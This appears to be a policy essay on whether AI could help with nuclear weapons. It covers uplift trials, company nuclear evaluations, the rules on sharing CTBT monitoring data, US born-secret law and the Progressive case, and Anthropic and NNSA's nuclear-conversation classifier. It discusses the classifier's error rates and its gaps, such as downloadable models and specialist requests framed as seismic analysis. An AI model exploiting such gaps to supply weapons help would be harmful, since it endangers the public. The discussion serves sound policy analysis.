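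This survey collected opinions, mostly from the United States and allied countries, and no experiment tested the answers. It also predates the much more capable AI models of 2026, so its judgements about scientific knowledge and troubleshooting may already be too cautious. Bajema and Zarka expected that the situation could change if AI worked with capable robots, mastered the basic laws of physics or began to advance science by itself. The survey's conclusion about fissile material should hold for longer because it doesn't depend on a model's knowledge.

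Experiments on biology offer a partial comparison. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. Anthropic ran uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons before it released Claude Opus 4, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Based on these and other biological tests, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them.

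A result like this is a reason to take AI assistance seriously, but it applies only partly to nuclear weapons. Finding information, planning and interpreting a failed experiment are similar in both fields. But someone learning ordinary laboratory biology can buy most supplies and repeat a failed step within days, so good advice may soon help them become skilled. A nuclear programme would get far fewer chances to practise on the real material. A trial could fairly test whether AI helps people find physics papers or machine an ordinary metal part, but neither result would show that they could make a weapon.

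### Testing AI models on nuclear questions

AI companies and the US government have tested models on nuclear subjects but have published little about the results. In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA was working with Anthropic to find out whether its models would give out sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* later said that the evaluations were continuing and that the partners had also built a filter for nuclear conversations.

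OpenAI recruited nine outside experts on radiological and nuclear subjects to question its earlier model o1. To judge the worst case, they used a version that had not learned to refuse dangerous requests. This kind of test measures what a model knows and how well it explains it, but not whether someone could use the answers in a workshop.

The companies publish less about nuclear weapons than about biology. In one Anthropic system card, the report that accompanies a new model, the table of contents shows at most a page on radiological and nuclear risks and several pages on biological tests. The protections Anthropic highlights for Claude Sonnet 5.5 cover chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) opens with ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but no separate rating for nuclear risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance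 Framework* still includes nuclear risks among those the company commits to managing.

This difference could mean that the companies consider nuclear weapons a smaller danger, because fissile material is so hard to get. Secrecy is another likely reason. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that NNSA had to keep some information classified even while working with the company. A would-be bomb maker could also use a detailed public score to judge which answers to trust. As a result, outsiders can't tell from the published record how much a 2026 model would help a competent physicist.

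The most informative test would probably be to repeat the Nth Country Experiment and give one group of physicists an AI model. If that group finished much sooner than the others, it would show that AI speeds up design work, but not whether it helps with manufacture. A weapons laboratory could run such a test in secret, and the public might learn very little from it. When Frank introduced the original briefings, he noted that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used no secret sources and that they had succeeded.

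## Who may see the data and what secrecy law covers

The governments that signed the CTBT have agreed to share its monitoring data freely among themselves. Under United States law, however, a nuclear weapon design can be secret even if a private citizen works it out at home. American law might therefore forbid anyone to pass on a design that an AI program inferred from explosion records, even though states have promised to share those records.

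### Who receives the monitoring data

Every signatory state can get all the data. The treaty's Protocol, printed in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), provides for "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to everything the IMS records, raw or processed. The treaty is not in force, but the CTBTO already provides this access. Authorised users in each country log in through a secure account, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. They receive automatic event lists one, four and six hours after an event, and a bulletin checked by analysts within two days. The archive goes back more than two decades.

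Many states have a national data centre, often at an earthquake institute or a radiation monitoring agency. The CTBTO (2026) runs a programme called National Data Centres for All, which aims to give every signatory the means to analyse the data.

The treaty lets states analyse the data by any method. A state can even ask the centre in Vienna to install the state's own software and calculate things that the standard reports leave out. States must keep confidential whatever the CTBTO gives them in confidence, and may use it only in connection with their rights and duties under the treaty. A government would find it hard to justify working out a rival's weapon design on those terms, but it could do the analysis on its own computers, where other governments would have trouble detecting it.

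Researchers work under much tighter rules. Access is free, but generally only organisations can apply, and all participants must sign a confidentiality contract, according to the CTBTO's *vDec*. Researchers receive data only for the places and dates their project needs. At most three people per contract may request data, and the CTBTO asks these people for their nationality. Researchers may publish their findings, but they may not publish the raw data or pass them on.

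The underlying policy, the CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), also requires researchers to send the organisation an advance copy of any publication. They can publish if it raises no objection within five working days. Researchers never receive the bulletins in which the CTBTO has screened out events that look natural or non-nuclear, presumably because the remaining events could cause a diplomatic row.

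Tsunami warning centres mainly need data quickly. By December 2025, 23 centres in 22 countries, including Russia and the United States, had signed agreements to receive data in near real time, according to the CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*. The data can arrive up to three minutes sooner than data from some other sources. They come from seismic and hydroacoustic stations, so they include no debris measurements.

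Anyone can download some of the records. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* notes that data from all the hydroacoustic stations on Australian, British and American territory have been freely available since 2014. It also lists public seismic stations that can partly replace closed IMS stations.

### Whether to restrict the data

Governments used to be more cautious. Randy Bell, then director of the CTBTO's data centre, said in *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015) that there had been concern "years ago" about using the data for anything except test monitoring. The IMS detected the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, but the CTBTO had no arrangement for sharing the data with warning centres. According to NTI's *Nuclear Testing*, the disaster helped persuade member states to allow some civil uses.

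Openness also matters for the test ban, because the treaty leaves states, not the CTBTO, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and they need the raw data to do so. When the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020, other governments could compare the accusation with the records. Without access, a country that had no sensors of its own would have had to trust either Washington or Beijing. Large powers would lose less. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos, told Oleson that the United States and other developed countries would always look first to their own sensors and intelligence.

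Outside researchers also help the CTBTO. Bell pointed out that what the CTBTO treats as noise may be a valuable signal to someone else, such as a scientist who studies whales. If that scientist finds a better way to extract the signal, the CTBTO can use the same method to look for smaller explosions. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* adds that data quality improves when many scientists examine the records.

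The argument for restricting the data is that governments can't undo a release. If a later program found design information in today's records, more than a hundred countries might already have copies. A cautious government might therefore want the CTBTO to delay the raw data, blur them or hold some back. The treaty gives this position some support, because it makes states' right to information subject to a duty to protect confidential details of civil and military activities. A state could argue that this duty covers its warhead. Other states would reply that the treaty promises them all the raw data and exists to expose the explosion that the state wants to keep confidential.

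Restricting seismic, underwater and infrasound records would have major drawbacks and probably achieve very little. The records seem to contain hardly any design information, and public stations record many of the same waves.

Restricting radionuclide data after an open-air test is easier to justify, because fresh debris can reveal what a bomb was made of. The CTBTO could report the amounts of certain agreed radionuclides and withhold the detailed spectra, much as the filter in an inspector's detector does. But states could then no longer check the analysis themselves, and a rival with suitable aircraft could still collect its own debris.

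### Secret from the moment it exists

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data, the American category for nuclear weapon information, is secret as soon as it exists and stays secret until an official acts to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule applies whether the information comes from a weapons laboratory, a company or a student who has never seen a classified document.

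It is a crime to pass on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" break the law, which allows it to act before publication.

Officials have sometimes used these powers against people with no wish to reveal secrets. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission insisted that several thousand copies of *Scientific American* be destroyed because they contained an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe was careful about secrecy, but the commission thought that such an eminent physicist gave something away just by writing on the subject, according to a 2021 review in *Inference* of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

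In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who was working with a private company, applied for three patents on using lasers for fusion power and learned that the government considered his work classified. Weapons scientists had already had similar ideas, but because their work was secret, Brueckner could argue that his invention was independent and perhaps came first. He filed a dozen more applications, and the two sides eventually reached a compromise.

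Restricted Data also seems to cover information about other countries' weapons. The U.S. Code lets officials remove information about foreign atomic programmes from the category when intelligence work requires it, which implies that the information starts there. An American who correctly inferred a Chinese warhead design from explosion data would therefore probably have created Restricted Data.

### The Progressive case

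In 1979 the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, and combined what they told him with other public information in an article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish it as "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it", and the department sued to stop publication.

The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger came from "the exposition of certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren had misgivings but granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication while the case continued.

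Such an order is called a prior restraint because it prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the government must show that publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Warren's order is a rare example of a court accepting that argument.

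Other people had begun to work out and circulate similar information, and in September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter that contained some of it. The government then dropped the case, ending the order, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. No appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. *Restricted Data*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the case as the only court test of the government's power to stop publication in this way, "with inconclusive results".

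Courts have never rejected the doctrine, so the government can still threaten to use it. But even before the internet, a court order against one magazine could not stop other people from finding and combining the same facts.

### When harmless facts add up

Although every ingredient was already public, the government's argument about combined concepts makes sense if each fact rules out a different set of possibilities, as the record and the rule from physics did in the toy case of 1,024 designs. AI makes it quicker and easier to combine facts this way, including for people who would not know where to look.

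Experts on nuclear security share this worry, though mainly about nuclear facilities. In 2025, a research centre in Vienna and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, held two meetings of AI developers and nuclear security specialists. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that participants generally saw the greatest risk in AI's ability to combine large amounts of detailed information. Licence applications, environmental studies and court papers already contain a lot about nuclear plants, but few people could piece it together without help. A model might also be able to guess what officials had blacked out. Some participants were less worried, because older software could also search large collections of documents.

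Secrecy can work well when a crucial piece of knowledge is not yet public. In 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would be an excellent material for nuclear reactors. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite, according to a history that Mark and Scher quote. But Szilard's group was withholding one result that nobody had published, whereas monitoring data and textbook physics have circulated for decades.

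A rule about combinations is also hard to limit. Classifying every fact that might contribute to a weapon would cover a large part of ordinary physics and engineering. If the government classified only the finished combination, as in the *Progressive* case, anyone with a capable AI model could recombine the facts in private.

### The law on a design inferred by AI

The legal analyses of 2025 and 2026 apply old rules to AI by analogy, because the *Progressive* case is still the main precedent. Zhang and Henderson think a model that gave bomb-building instructions might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. Federal officials who suspected this could subpoena the developer and examine the model's answers.

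Secrecy law may apply differently to models that stay on a company's servers and models that anyone can download. A company can filter the answers of a model on its own servers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Filtering is extremely difficult once people can download and alter a model. If users could retrieve nuclear secrets from its weights, the weights might be born secret, and releasing them might be illegal.

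A company's claim that it never meant to harm the United States might not protect it. In the *Progressive* case, Warren seems to have assumed the publisher had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information could be harmful. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned about the danger. That risk could discourage companies from publishing honest warnings.

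TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) puts more weight on free speech, arguing in general terms that a chatbot's words are speech and that the law protects speech "precisely because it is powerful". Mark and Scher take a position in between. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, but not the model's weights. They draw on a 1990s dispute over encryption software in which, they say, an appeals court declined to treat machine-readable code as speech. That decision doesn't bind other courts. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could more easily block the release of a model than the publication of one of its answers.

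The doctrine creates a problem for inferred designs because nobody outside a weapons laboratory could tell whether a design was correct. Officials could not confirm it without revealing a secret, and they might restrict an incorrect design to be safe. The Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips wrote a bomb design from public information in the 1970s. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work, while Inference reports that Bethe dismissed the design as worthless.

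American law also has limited reach. It could stop an American company from distributing a design its model inferred, but it could not stop a foreign intelligence service from running a similar program on its own copy of the IMS archive.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act may already override state laws on AI and nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson want federal officials to publish clear thresholds, because private conversations with the government may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller developers that will follow. They also ask whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

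### Filters for AI models

Anthropic and NNSA have tried to control what users do with a model. On 21 August 2025 they announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)). NNSA staff had spent a year testing Claude, Anthropic's model, in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of warning signs that was not too secret to share with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier.

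The company tested the classifier on artificial prompts so that it did not have to show users' conversations to the government. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly, catching 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and flagging none of the harmless ones.

These figures also show roughly how many harmless prompts the test included. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if h is the share of prompts that were harmful,

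0.052 × h = 0.038

which gives h as about 0.73. Of 300 prompts, only about 80 would then have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 80 without a mistake.

That matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 are concerning, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the concerning conversations and about 100 harmless ones. After Anthropic began using the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged test questions from Anthropic staff who did not know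 that it was running.

The classifier is designed to flag people who seem to want help with a weapon. It would probably be less useful against a specialist who asked a model to analyse seismic records, since someone who monitors the test ban could make the same request. It also protects only the models of companies that use it. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI has also committed to managing nuclear risks, but the classifier is unusual in that its test figures are public.

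In 2026 the US government also began to intervene in the release of the most capable models, for reasons that go well beyond nuclear weapons. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the government had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The Center for American Progress wants any such restrictions to come with mandatory disclosure and a right to challenge them in court. A clear law would help developers, but Mark and Scher doubt that ordinary rule-making can keep up with AI.

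### Comparing controls on data, models and materials

| Control | What it could prevent | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold seismic and sound records | Very little | States can't check accusations, and science and disaster warning suffer | Public stations and existing copies |
| Withhold detailed debris spectra | Some insight into a bomb's materials | States have to trust the CTBTO's analysis | Rivals can collect their own debris |
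| Guard weapons laboratories' files and trained models | Theft of actual design information | Slower work for authorised staff | Insiders |
| Filter models on company servers | Easy help for people without expertise | False alarms and less privacy | Downloadable models |
| Block the release of model weights | A leak that nobody can reverse | Less open research, and court cases | Models from other countries |
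| Control nuclear material | A first bomb, whatever its design | Guards, inspections and political bargaining | States that already have material |

For a terrorist group, the main obstacle is getting nuclear material. Case Lackner and Kara think a modern weapon is probably beyond such a group, but that it might manage a crude device using information already public. The most useful data to protect would then be details of the sites where governments and companies store nuclear material. Filters on AI models could also help by blocking requests for help with planning a theft or an attack on a plant.

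Material controls are also the best safeguard against a new nuclear-armed state, though they depend partly on secrecy. Gernot Zippe, an engineer whom the Soviet Union held after the Second World War, started with an outdated centrifuge and literature and developed a far better machine for enriching uranium. He took the design west after his release in 1956, and Inference reports that Iran's centrifuges are modified versions of it. Wellerstein argues that nuclear weapons should have been easy to control "from a technical standpoint" because enrichment plants are large. He blames politics for the failure to control them.

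A state that already has nuclear weapons doesn't need stolen material or a chatbot's basic advice. If it wanted to improve its warheads, it would find a rival laboratory's test records, or a model trained on them, far more useful than anything in the CTBTO's archive.
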